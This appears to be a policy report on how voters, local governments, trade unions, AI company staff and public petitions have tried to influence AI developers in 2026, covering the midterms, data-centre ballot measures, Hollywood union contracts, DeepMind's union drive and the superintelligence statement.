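NBC's exit poll is the main evidence that AI affected how people voted. *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports that 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" in their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor, for a total of 56%. Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* says the same 56% referred to "AI and data centers". The difference matters because someone worried about noise from a nearby data centre may have no opinion on frontier models. Two-thirds of voters said AI itself would harm society more than it would help.

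The 56% who called data centres crucial include voters moved in either direction by the issue, though supporters of data centres were probably few, since 76% of voters opposed having a new one in their community. Voters could also call other issues crucial. When CNN asked voters for their top concern, 39% chose the economy, 32% democracy and 14% immigration, according to The Blaze's *Early exit polling shows very unhappy voters* (2026). Health care, foreign policy and crime made up the remaining 15%, so either AI was not an option or almost nobody chose it.

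### Did voters punish the industry?

Compared with 2024, Democrats gained at least 44 seats in the House and nine in the Senate. Most of the evidence suggests that the result was more a referendum on Trump than on AI. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and in 2018, when Trump was also president and AI was hardly an issue, Democrats gained about 40 House seats. Aidan Yao, an investment strategist, disagreed, telling Reuters that the result looked more like a referendum on AI than on Trump.

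Voters also gave other reasons. About 40% said they wanted to express opposition to Trump, and just under 20% support for him, according to Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms*. About 70% of voters under 30 chose Democrats for the House, after splitting roughly evenly in 2024. CBS News found that people who thought the economy was bad, or whose finances had worsened, favoured Democrats.

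*Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, published in Talking Points Memo, comes closest to testing AI's separate effect. It describes its authors' August 2026 survey of 1,000 adults. Among people who opposed local data centres, 48% planned to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25% for the Republican. The link between opposing data centres and planning to vote Democratic remained after adjusting for party, ideology and demographics. This is only a correlation. Some people may have turned against data centres because Trump promoted them, in which case their dislike of Trump would explain both answers.

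Before the election, AI ranked low among voters' priorities. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), 44% of registered voters said AI was very important to their vote, compared with 84% for the economy. That put AI eleventh of 16 issues. It mattered more to supporters of Democratic candidates (54%) than to supporters of Republican ones (34%). A September poll by the *New York Times* and Siena University found that 61% of likely voters opposed building AI data centres, but that most had other priorities. On handling the issue, 42% trusted Republicans more and 40% trusted Democrats more, according to TechRadar's *Surprise surprise, AI data centers are still incredibly unpopular across the US*.

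Low rankings among voters' concerns could understate the effect of data centres, because a voter who blames them for a higher electricity bill may name the cost of living as the main concern. Pew also found that 61% of voters disliked politicians who supported nearby data centres, while 8% liked such politicians. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, reversed his position and announced a halt to new data centre permits, but still lost to Gina Hinojosa, who told voters that the halt existed "in name only".

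AI probably won Democrats some votes, especially where data centres were a local issue, but there is no good evidence that it decided control of either chamber. Local ballot measures on data centres, which passed almost everywhere, are better evidence of what voters think of them, because voters were not choosing between candidates or parties.

Politicians may draw a stronger conclusion from the election than the data support. Alex Jacquez of the progressive group Groundwork Collective expects members of Congress to fear voters on AI more than they fear industry spending. If he is right, the election could influence AI policy even if AI changed few votes. But Leading the Future says it will spend again in 2028, and for now it mainly needs to block laws, which is easier than passing them.

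### What the new majorities can do by themselves

Investigations, unlike laws, need no presidential approval. From January 2027 Democrats will chair the committees of both chambers and will be able to hold hearings and issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to testify or hand over documents. A committee could demand OpenAI's internal records of the Hugging Face breach and question its engineers under oath. If OpenAI complied, Congress would obtain information, the second degree of influence, without passing a law.

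Enforcing a subpoena is slower. A chamber can hold a company in contempt, but Trump's Justice Department would decide whether to prosecute. The chamber can sue instead, but a lawsuit can take months or longer. The Senate majority can also reject Trump's nominees, including those for the Commerce Department, which would house the proposed AI regulator.

Democrats have promised to use these powers. Senator Ed Markey wrote that they would print so many subpoenas that they would need to "plant new forests." According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats and outside groups have outlined an oversight agenda that includes AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents, federal agencies' use of AI for surveillance, and exports of AI chips. Members of both parties have also formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus to help Congress respond when AI systems malfunction, but a caucus cannot issue subpoenas.

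Congress has not decided who will lead the investigations. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker of the House, declined in October to rule out a special committee on AI. Some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one because it would take work away from them. Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as their leader over Chris Van Hollen, who had supported a joint committee on AI. Schumer has not said whether he wants one.

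A company may act when it expects hard questions. Before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to testify in early December about chip sales to China, Nvidia announced that some foreign cloud companies would have to verify where its chips are. The hearings were only one source of pressure, since Congress was also considering stricter export rules and Huang was at the centre of a scandal. Nvidia supplies frontier developers but isn't one of them, and no frontier developer is known to have changed how it builds or tests models because of the election.

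## Local votes against data centres

Voters in ten US states decided 41 local measures on data centres on the same day they elected the new Congress. Companies train and run their AI models in data centres, which need land, electricity, water and permits. Local bodies can refuse these, although they cannot tell a company such as OpenAI how to test a model.

### What local bodies can refuse

A large data centre usually needs permission from several bodies. A city or county council decides whether to rezone farmland for industry, and in many places residents can overturn its decision in a referendum. A state's utility regulator and grid operator decide when and on what terms a site can connect. If the developer builds its own gas plant instead, it needs an air permit. A city that owns its waterworks can refuse to supply the site with water, and legislators can withhold tax breaks.

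Voters can also remove officials who approve data centres. In November, voters in Piqua, Ohio, recalled three city commissioners, including the mayor, a year after they approved a data centre for Meta, according to WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities*. Voters in Urbana, also in Ohio, recalled their mayor with 73% of the vote.

### What the November measures say

Published counts of the results vary. NDTV Profit reported that 43 cities voted for restrictions, and Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) cites a consultancy's count of 44 measures. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), from the election reference site Ballotpedia, gives the best-documented count, in which the side favouring limits won 40 of 41 votes. Four of those 40 were in Wilmington, Ohio, so that side won in at most 37 places.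 The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people, which rejected a new review requirement for some developments.

| Result | Number of votes |
|---|---|
| Full ban on data centres | 5 |
| Partial ban, in many cases only on large ones | 12 |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 |
| New conditions, such as voter approval or financial guarantees | 5 |
| Refusal of a rezoning, land use or agreement for a particular site | 6 |
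| Non-binding vote against data centres | 9 |

Ohio held 21 of the 41 votes. Seven of its eight partial bans apply to data centres that draw more than 25 megawatts, according to WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026). At OpenAI's ratio of chips to power at the end of 2025, a 25-megawatt site could hold the equivalent of about 23,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Those chips would need about four months to perform the 10²⁶ operations at which California's safety law begins to apply. The cap therefore allows an ordinary data centre but excludes the campuses that frontier developers now want, some of which would draw more than a gigawatt. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) notes that critics call such thresholds arbitrary and hard to measure. One Kansas measure is based on water use instead and bans for ten years any data centre that consumes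 more than 100,000 gallons a day, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026).

The measures mostly affect future projects. State law often protects developers that already have their approvals, and WVXU expects Ohio projects with permits to go ahead largely as planned. Cleanview, a firm that tracks data centre projects, put the capacity directly affected at 1.6 to 1.9 gigawatts or more in *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America’s Planned Data Centers*, counting only projects of known size. Meta's planned 1.4-gigawatt campus in Piqua may survive the ban because the city approved it before the vote.

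### From town moratoria to state pauses

Local governments had been refusing data centres for more than a year by then. St. Charles, Missouri, banned their construction for a year in August 2025, and three Indiana counties suspended projects that year, according to KBIA's *Temporarily banning data centers draws interest from some state, local officials* (2026). The first ballot measure came in April 2026 in Port Washington, Wisconsin. Route Fifty's *Data centers hit the ballot this year* (2026) reported that 66% voted to require voter approval for large districts that use future property taxes to pay for development. Commissioners in Hood County, Texas, however, rejected a moratorium after a state senator threatened legal action.

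State governments then took up the idea. Maine's governor vetoed a statewide moratorium, according to MultiState, but on July 14 Governor Hochul of New York paused state environmental permits for very large new data centres for up to a year. On August 3 Governor Abbott of Texas ordered regulators to stop connecting new data centres to the state's main grid until the regulators had audited the applicants, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026).

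The Texas order uses grid connections to make data centre companies disclose information. Jacobs's *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects* reports that regulators had asked 377 companies about their water and power use, and only 28 had replied. Under Abbott's order, a company that withholds this information, or the names of its owners, cannot connect. Sites that generate their own power or are outside the main grid are exempt. KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) estimated that about 300 large projects could face delays.

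Other governors have used financial measures. Scripps News' *Trump wants communities to embrace data centers, but opposition is growing* (2026) reported that Arizona's Katie Hobbs signed a three-year pause on new tax breaks, and that Pennsylvania's Josh Shapiro ordered new projects to get local approval and show how they will pay for their power.

The bills in Congress mostly concern costs too. On November 9 the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which would direct federal energy regulators to protect other customers from the costs of supplying data centres. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) also describes a House bill that would make data centres pay the full cost of their energy and infrastructure, and a Senate bill that would tie their tax benefits to efficiency standards. Some senior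 House Democrats want a national moratorium, but President Trump, who called the Texas pause "a mistake", could veto it.

### Project Blue in Arizona

A dispute near Tucson shows how a refusal can change a project without stopping it. In 2025 Beale Infrastructure proposed Project Blue, a $3.6 billion data centre campus on 290 acres of desert owned by Pima County. The county agreed in June to rezone and sell the land. Beale also wanted the city of Tucson to annex the site and supply it with water.

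Residents formed the No Desert Data Center Coalition, which objected to Project Blue's demand for water and electricity and accused officials of acting in secret. Hundreds of people joined its campaign. In August 2025 the city council voted unanimously against any involvement in the project, so its developer, Beale, lost access to city water, according to the Arizona Daily Star's *Beale drilling two wells at Project Blue data center site*.

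Beale kept the site but changed the design. In a revised agreement with the county that December, it promised a closed-loop cooling system, which recirculates the same water for years. The company now expects to use 17 to 22 acre-feet of water a year, which it says is about as much as two or three restaurants use. The land sale closed on 24 December.

The new design met the main complaint about water, but Beale's new wells will draw groundwater, whereas Tucson would eventually have supplied treated wastewater. Air cooling also often needs more electricity, according to ABC15's *Two Southern Arizona data centers move forward*, and electricity was the opponents' other concern. The state attorney general, the city and local organisers all asked regulators to reconsider the project's power agreement. A judge rejected the coalition's claim that the county had hidden the purpose of the rezoning,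 according to KGUN 9's *Land prep begins for Project Blue construction*.

Contractors began clearing the land in spring 2026. *Project Blue aims for 2028 finish as data center proposals multiply* (Kunichoff, 2026) reports that Beale was still aiming in December to finish in 2028. According to KGUN 9's *Data center moves forward*, the town council of nearby Marana had already voted unanimously in January to rezone about 600 acres for another Beale data centre, after construction workers filled rows of seats at the meeting to support it.

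### Who opposes data centres, and why

In an August poll, 75% of Americans said they would oppose a data centre near their home. A year earlier, opinion had been roughly even, according to Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026). The change has affected both parties. Before the election, Cleanview's *Voters Will Soon Decide the Fate of America's Trillion Dollar AI Buildout* (2026) reported that Ohio's Republican and Democratic candidates for governor had each proposed a pause.

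Much of the organising is local, and residents' petitions produced more than half of the November measures. Fortune (2026) reported that the number of active opposition groups rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 within months. Black-led environmental groups have been prominent since their campaign against xAI's site in Memphis, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). They object that companies often put data centres in communities that already suffer from industrial pollution. Building workers, chambers of commerce and many local officials support data centres because they want the jobs and tax revenue.

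Electricity bills are a central complaint. Isabel Nissley, who covered the Ohio votes for WVXU, met people who already struggled with household budgets and feared even higher electricity bills. Others mentioned noise, pollution, water and secretive dealings between companies and officials. Distrust of the companies is explicit in Perry, Ohio, where 87% of voters approved a rule requiring developers seeking tax incentives to first post a bond backing their promises about jobs and revenue.

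Few of these complaints are about AI itself. The caps in the Ohio measures do not depend on what a site's computers do, so they apply equally to a video streaming service and a frontier AI developer. Angela Huffman, who organised against a project in Upper Sandusky, says she does not oppose AI. Some politicians do connect the two, including William Lawrence, a newly elected House Democrat from Michigan who campaigned against local data centres and called for a pause on AI development. But a company could answer most objections without changing its models if it covered its full power costs, reused its water and built far from houses.

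### How much opposition has stopped

Estimates of the projects lost vary widely by source. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) found that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, between January and March. PYMNTS's *Community Resistance Emerges as Major Obstacle to US Data Center Expansion* (2026) puts the same tracker's total for all of 2025 at about $156 billion.

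*Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (Heatmap News, 2026) counts $260 billion in cancelled projects for the first nine months of 2026, even though it excludes delays. Half of that total came from July to September. A third tracker, Relae, counted 16 cancelled projects worth only $64 billion in those three months, according to *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026). Local governments stopped 11 of the 16 with denials or zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five.

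Developers never disclose the planned investment for about 40% of projects, which helps explain why the totals differ so much. It is also hard to know which projects would have gone ahead without protests. *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 are facing delays* (Sims, 2026) reports that analysts at Sightline Climate expected developers to delay or cancel 30% to 50% of the American AI data centres planned for 2026, mainly because they could not get enough power or electrical equipment.

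Much more data centre capacity is under construction than has been blocked. In November 2026, developers were building 58 gigawatts in the United States, nearly as much as the 65 gigawatts already operating, according to satellite images analysed in Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* (2026). The November ballot measures directly affect about 3% as much capacity as is being built. Projects that broke ground in 2026 will cost about $1 trillion to build and equip, almost four times Heatmap News' figure for cancelled projects.

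The one sign of a slowdown came from July to September, when developers started building 8.4 gigawatts of data centres, down 28% from the previous quarter, as cancellations rose. But October was the second-biggest month on record for new starts, including a 720-megawatt building in West Virginia for Anthropic and a 461-megawatt one in Michigan for Oracle and OpenAI. Moving a few buildings this large by a month can change a quarter's total considerably, so the dip is weak evidence that protests slowed construction overall.

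### Does refusal only move construction elsewhere?

The usual objection to local bans is that developers move to the next town or state, which gets the jobs while AI development continues at the same pace. *New York’s Temporary Data Center Moratorium Could Mean Permanent Losses* (Getlen, 2026) described in late July how New York's pause could benefit states with looser rules. New York had 205 megawatts in operation, while developers were planning almost 99 gigawatts in Texas, which announced its own pause eleven days after Getlen's piece.

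Developers can easily move a project while most places still welcome data centres, but moving gets harder as more places refuse them. After the November elections, nine states had a governor or governor-elect who had promised or imposed a pause on data centres, and those states hold 41% of the country's planned capacity, according to Cleanview. All of OpenAI's planned data centres are in states where a new governor backed a pause. Most of its Project Jupiter campus in New Mexico is already under construction, but the gas plants meant to power it still need an air permit, and the incoming governor has promised stricter standards for new permits.

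Developers blocked by a local vote could build in Oklahoma, Florida or Alabama, where candidates who supported moratoria lost, or abroad. A counterargument is that suitable sites are scarce, because each needs a very large supply of electricity and equipment that manufacturers cannot deliver quickly. A company that loses a site may have to wait again for both. Sightline's findings support this, but the same shortages make it harder to tell how much delay local opposition causes. National Law Review reports early signs that approved sites with power are becoming more valuable and could rent for more. Higher rents would raise costs for OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent most of their computing power, and benefit companies that already own such sites.

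The 41% figure probably overstates what the pauses can stop. Developers never build many of the projects they announce. Texas's grid operator has requests for 474 gigawatts, more than five times the state's record demand, and National Law Review's *Texas Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending a Statewide Audit* describes a large share of them as speculative. Most of the governors have also promised to let construction resume once new rules are in place, and several will have to negotiate those rules with Republican legislators.

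### The effect on AI developers

Local opposition has reached the first degree of influence. After the November votes, an industry group, Infrastructure for America, announced a voluntary pledge on transparency, community investment and strain on local power and water. The Texas audit could reach the second degree by obtaining information, but that information would cover power, water and ownership and reveal little about the models.

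Opponents have made some developers move, redesign or abandon data centres, but no frontier developer is known to have postponed a training run or trained a smaller model as a result. Several large states acting together could reach the fourth degree, because a developer that cannot add computing power must eventually train fewer or smaller models, or make better use of the chips it has. The effect would take time to appear, because data centres typically take 12 to 18 months to build, so those already under construction will keep adding capacity into 2028.

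## Trade unions and AI company staff

AI companies need skilled people, who can refuse to work. Trade unions have used this power to limit how film studios and ports use AI and other automation, but no union has yet won a contract that limits what a frontier developer builds.

### The Hollywood strikes of 2023

The Writers Guild of America (WGA), which represents American screenwriters, went on strike on May 2, 2023. Its members could return to work on September 27 (DLA Piper, 2023), after 148 days. The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, was on strike for 118 days, from July 14 to November 9. Both unions wanted more money from streaming services and limits on the use of AI.

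The strikes cost some studios much more than others. Warner Bros. Discovery expected them to reduce its 2023 earnings by $300 million to $500 million. Netflix, which had a large stock of finished programmes, raised its forecast of that year's free cash flow by $1.5 billion, partly because it was spending less on production. The strikes lasted so long partly because a studio saves money when filming stops and loses it later, when it runs short of new films and series.

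The main rules on AI in the writers' 2023 contract, according to the WGA's *Artificial Intelligence*, are these:

- *Authorship.* AI is not a writer, and its output does not count as "literary material". If a studio hands a writer an AI-generated screenplay, it must treat that person as the first writer and cannot pay only a rewrite fee.
- *Disclosure.* A studio must tell writers when material it gives them includes AI-generated text.
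- *Choice.* Writers may use AI if the studio agrees, but the studio cannot require it.
- *Training.* The contract does not settle whether anyone may train AI on scripts. The guild only reserved the right to argue that the contract or the law forbids it.

The actors' contract mainly covers digital replicas, which are computer-made copies of a performer's voice or appearance. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Digital Replicas* (2024) distinguishes copies that a producer makes while employing an actor, for example by scanning them, from those the producer creates independently. Producers must generally get the actor's consent and pay. But SAG-AFTRA told its members that a producer may refuse to hire someone who withholds consent, so the rule probably protects stars better than unknown actors. On training data, the union decided to wait for the courts and the US Copyright Office.

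### What the 2026 contracts added

Both unions renewed their contracts in 2026 without a strike.

| Subject | 2023 contract | 2026 contract |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated scripts | Do not count as a writer's work, and studios must disclose them | Unchanged |
| Training AI on scripts | Guild reserves its legal rights | Studios must also notify the guild of certain paid licences |
| Digital replicas of actors | Consent and payment | Kept, with further limits |
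| Synthetic performers, who copy no particular person | Notice to the union and bargaining | Producers must also show "significant additional value" |

The new clause on training is narrow. A studio must notify the guild when it sells an unaffiliated company a licence to train a public, commercial AI system on writers' scripts (WGA, 2026). The guild can then ask for a meeting about the licence, "including remuneration, if any". The contract obliges studios only to meet and discuss, although Infobae's *Los guionistas de Hollywood ratificaron el contrato de cuatro años* (2026) reported that they had agreed to negotiate. A studio that trained its own private model would not have to notify the guild under this clause.

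The clause also does not help against a developer that copied scripts without a licence, which the Hollywood unions accuse AI companies of doing. The WGA and SAG-AFTRA took that complaint to court in October 2026, when they filed a brief supporting the *New York Times* in its lawsuit against Microsoft and OpenAI.

Before the actors' talks, observers expected SAG-AFTRA to demand a "Tilly Tax", named after the AI-generated actress Tilly Norwood. A producer who used a synthetic performer would have paid a union fund what a human actor would have earned. Studio sources called this a nonstarter, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*. Under the compromise, the producer must notify the union, bargain with it and show that the synthetic performer adds significant value. If the two sides cannot agree, the union can ask an arbitrator for damages, which may exceed an actor's pay.

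The contract does not define "significant additional value". Its commitment is also fairly weak, since it says producers "do not intend" to use synthetic performers in human roles without such value (Screen Global Production, *SAG-AFTRA reveals details of new four-year deal with producers*, 2026). The union expects each case to take about a month. On a tight shooting schedule, that delay could deter producers more than the additional-value test.

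The unions had less power than in 2023 because the studios were making fewer films and series. John August, who helped lead the writers' negotiations, told the Los Angeles Times that members' first reaction was relief at avoiding another conflict "in the midst of this contraction" (*Writers Guild members ratify new contract with studios*, 2026). The guild's health plan had lost $122 million in 2023 and 2024, partly because the strike had reduced work (TheWrap, *WGA Members Overwhelmingly Vote to Ratify New Studio Deal With 90.4% Approval*). The writers' main gain in 2026 was $321 million to rescue that plan. More than 90% of voters in each union approved the contracts, though only about 19% of eligible actors voted (Dalton, *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers*, 2026).

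According to SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026), both contracts last four years instead of the usual three, a change the studios had proposed. The unions have agreed not to strike while a contract is in force, so they can do little to force better AI terms before mid-2030, more than two years after OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher.

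### Why strikes reach companies that use AI first

A strike works when an employer needs the workers now and cannot replace them. Dockworkers are a clearer example than screenwriters because a port cannot unload ships in advance. About 45,000 members of the International Longshoremen's Association stopped work at American ports from Maine to Texas on October 1, 2024. They returned three days later, after employers offered a 62% pay rise over six years. The two sides settled their dispute over automation in January 2025, a week before a second strike could begin. The contract, which runs until September 2030, keeps a ban on fully automated equipment and allows partly automated machines only with job protections.

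The writers' strike threatened OpenAI much less than the studios, because OpenAI did not employ the writers and already had a large supply of text for training. A union contract binds only the employers that sign it, so the Writers Guild of America can stop a studio from making writers use ChatGPT but cannot tell OpenAI how to build it. The guild could put indirect pressure on OpenAI if studios bought less AI, but there are too few studios to matter much to a company of that size. Electricians who build data centres have more leverage over AI developers, but they mostly want the projects to go ahead because they provide work.

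The AFL-CIO union federation also focuses on employers that use AI. Its Workers First Initiative on AI, which began in October 2025, calls for stronger bargaining rights, limits on harmful uses of AI at work, better training and more transparency. One of its principles extends beyond workplace use and would give workers a say in AI research and development.

Microsoft had already accepted part of this programme. In December 2023 it promised the federation that it would take workers' views into account when developing AI and respect their right to unionise. That month its video game subsidiary ZeniMax agreed to notify unionised staff when AI might affect their work and, if they asked, to bargain over it. The union can enforce the specific terms of the ZeniMax agreement, but these cover only its members' own jobs. Although Microsoft's promise covers the development of AI, it is so general that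 the federation would struggle to show a breach.

### Google's staff and military AI

Employees of AI companies can pressure them directly. The best-known success came in 2018, when Google was helping the US Defense Department analyse drone video in a programme called Project Maven. About 4,000 employees signed a petition against it and about a dozen resigned. Within about two months, Google announced it would not renew the contract. It also promised not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms.

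The staff had reached the third degree of influence by changing how their employer let others use its technology. But the Pentagon continued Maven with other companies, and the system has reportedly helped to select targets in the Iran war, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*. Google removed its promise from its website in February 2025, less than seven years after making it, as Mint's *Why Google DeepMind workers in UK are trying to unionise* recounts. The WGA's rules on AI are safer because a studio cannot cancel them on its own.

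In April 2026 about 600 employees asked Google not to take on classified military work, but it signed a contract that lets the Pentagon use its AI for any lawful purpose. The terms exclude domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control", but give Google no right to veto the government's decisions, according to Engadget's *Google’s Pentagon AI deal reportedly drove the DeepMind team to unionize*. Google's current principles call for human oversight and respect for international law and human rights. The company told reporters that it checks public-sector contracts against them, according to Hindustan Times' *Google DeepMind employees resign over Pentagon AI deals, citing ethical concerns*. But Google can see little of what the military does with its models on a classified network.

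The petition had far fewer signatures than the one in 2018. Google had fired 28 employees in 2024 for protesting against Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government. Refusing the Pentagon had also become riskier. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon had agreed to similar terms. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk" and told defence contractors to stop using its products.

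Some of the Google staff who opposed the contract then left. Alex Turner, a safety researcher, resigned in June, saying senior managers had insisted Google would not sign, according to Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations*. Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori followed in October. Liguori, who had worked on electricity grids, not weapons, had helped organise a demonstration outside the London office in February. She told interviewers afterwards, "We should have gone on strike this year," according to HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*. The resignations attracted a lot of publicity, but the Pentagon contract stayed in place.

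### The union drive at DeepMind

Staff at Google DeepMind in London are trying to become the first unionised workforce at a frontier developer. In spring 2026, staff who already belonged to the Communication Workers Union (CWU) held a vote, and 98% of those who took part backed a request for recognition. Google correctly pointed out that the staff as a whole had not voted, though some headlines called it a vote to unionise. The organisers want Google to stop the American and Israeli militaries from using its AI, restore the 2018 promise and create an independent ethics body. They also want each employee to have the right to refuse projects on moral grounds.

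In May, Google declined to voluntarily recognise the CWU and another union, Unite, but agreed to talks at Acas, Britain's conciliation service (tportal, *Pobuna u Googleovu AI carstvu*). The talks failed, and on November 12 the unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, a public body, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot (Bot Mutiny, *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot*, 2026). A CWU official accused management of treating the talks as a "box-ticking exercise", while Google said it had acted in good faith. Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026) reports that by December about 1,200 employees were expecting a ballot, which would be decided by a simple majority of those voting.

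Winning the ballot would not give the union a say over military contracts. When the committee imposes recognition on an employer, the union gains the right to bargain over pay, hours and holidays. Google argues that this right does not cover its choice of customers and technologies, and Semafor's *UK Google DeepMind staff vote to unionize* (2026) also mentions the legal limits. Google could agree to discuss more, but it would not have to.

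British law protects strikers only if their dispute is mainly about employment matters, such as working conditions or how an employer allocates work. A strike to end the Pentagon contract might fail that test. The demand for a right to refuse projects concerns employees' own duties, so it fits the law better and is probably the one the union has the best chance of winning. If enough specialists used that right, Google might have trouble staffing military projects that it had not agreed to drop.

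The staff have already won a smaller change. Some DeepMind contracts in Britain barred employees for life from criticising the company. Kirsch challenged this clause in a formal disclosure in September and said nothing changed. On October 21 he published it, and Liguori described it to the BBC. Nine days later a Google executive told staff the company would not enforce the clause against people who left, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag*. Google also removed the lifelong restriction from new contracts and by December was preparing to amend existing ones, Steinhorn reported.

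This affects outside oversight because much of what the public knows about developers comes from people who have worked for them. British law already cancels any contract term that would block legally protected whistleblowing, but an employee may not want to go to court against Google to enforce that. OpenAI made a similar retreat in May 2024, after journalists revealed that departing staff could lose their shares if they criticised the company, and released most of them from that condition.

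### How OpenAI's staff used their leverage

AI workers showed their power most clearly in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he returned, and within five days the company had agreed to reinstate him. They succeeded without a union because almost all of them acted together and another employer was ready to hire them. But they used their leverage against the board, whose legal duty was to put OpenAI's public mission ahead of profit. Many employees also owned shares that would have lost much of their value if the company collapsed.

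In 2026 OpenAI's staff objected to the political spending of its president, Greg Brockman, who had helped fund the super PAC Leading the Future. At a tense meeting in May they pressed Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, to clarify the company's links with the group, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. On June 1 OpenAI said in a statement that no outside political group spoke for it, which reassured some staff.

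In September, about four months after that meeting, Brockman told staff that he had no plans to make his second donation (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*, used internal messages to credit the employees with his decision. Bad publicity from the campaign against Alex Bores gave Brockman another reason to stop. The group kept his first donation and went on spending, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). The employees influenced how one executive used his own money, but not how OpenAI builds or tests its models.

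### Could a strike slow a frontier developer?

A DeepMind employee told The National that some staff have discussed a "research strike", in which they would stop improving Gemini, Google's main AI model (*Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military*, 2026). Google would lose little revenue at first because it could still sell the existing version, but it would suffer later, when the next model was delayed. Liguori thinks the damage would come sooner because models need constant maintenance.

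A long strike would hurt an AI company because its rivals release new models every few months. DeepMind's researchers are also hard to replace. Steinhorn reports that the company worries about losing them and has not laid anyone off for years. If a strike delayed the next Gemini model, the staff would have reached the fourth degree of influence. But OpenAI and Anthropic would carry on and might hire some of the strikers. To slow frontier AI as a whole, staff at several companies would have to strike together, and most of them have no union to organise this.

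In the United States, 3.7% of workers in computing and mathematical jobs belong to a union, compared with about 10% of all workers. High pay and company shares give AI researchers less reason to join and more to lose from a strike. Interest in unions is growing at Google, Meta and Microsoft as layoffs and surveillance of staff increase, according to Steinhorn. Law360's *Google Inks Deal With Prospect Union Under New UK Rules* reported that in autumn 2026 another British union, Prospect, used new access rules to reach an agreement with Google. The agreement lets Prospect speak to Google's UK staff, which only gives it a chance to recruit them.

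Automation could weaken the staff's bargaining power before they have organised. If systems like OpenAI's automated research intern can run experiments with little supervision, a company could keep much of its research going through a strike. Some employees may become more valuable for a while, because losing an engineer who directs a hundred AI agents would stop more work than losing one who writes code without them. But a company that depends on fewer people can also afford to pay each of them more to stay at work.

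Less specialised AI workers have already faced this problem. In 2025 the contractor GlobalLogic dismissed more than 200 people who rated and corrected the answers of Google's AI, during a dispute over pay and conditions. WIRED reported that internal documents suggested the company was using the raters' work to train an AI system that could replace them. The organisers at DeepMind want a union now, before Google can replace its researchers with AI too.

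## Public campaigns and citizens' panels

Most people who sign an open letter about AI don't control anything a developer needs, so the letter can only work by persuading someone who does, such as a legislator, an investor or an employee.

### The statement on superintelligence

The best-known recent petition calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at almost all mental tasks. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American nonprofit, released the 30-word *Statement on Superintelligence* on October 22, 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The prohibition would last until there is both broad scientific consensus that developers can build superintelligence safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in".

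The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed, said this was not a ban "in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. The organisers did not specify who would judge whether the conditions had been met, or how many scientists and voters would have to agree.

FLI recruited signatories from well outside AI research. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed alongside Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, Prince Harry, evangelical leaders and an AI adviser to the pope. An AP report, Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*, interpreted including Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck as an attempt to reach Trump's movement.

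An early newsletter from the Center for AI Safety reported more than 50,000 signatures. The statement's website lists 71,390 in an undated count, including 5,000 that the campaign group Ekō collected. The total may have grown since.

FLI also published a poll of Americans, summarised in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026). In the poll, 64% said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and 73% wanted robust regulation. Only 5% supported the present, unregulated course. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", but that figure includes everyone who was undecided. The 64% is a better measure of support for the statement, though the campaign itself commissioned the poll.

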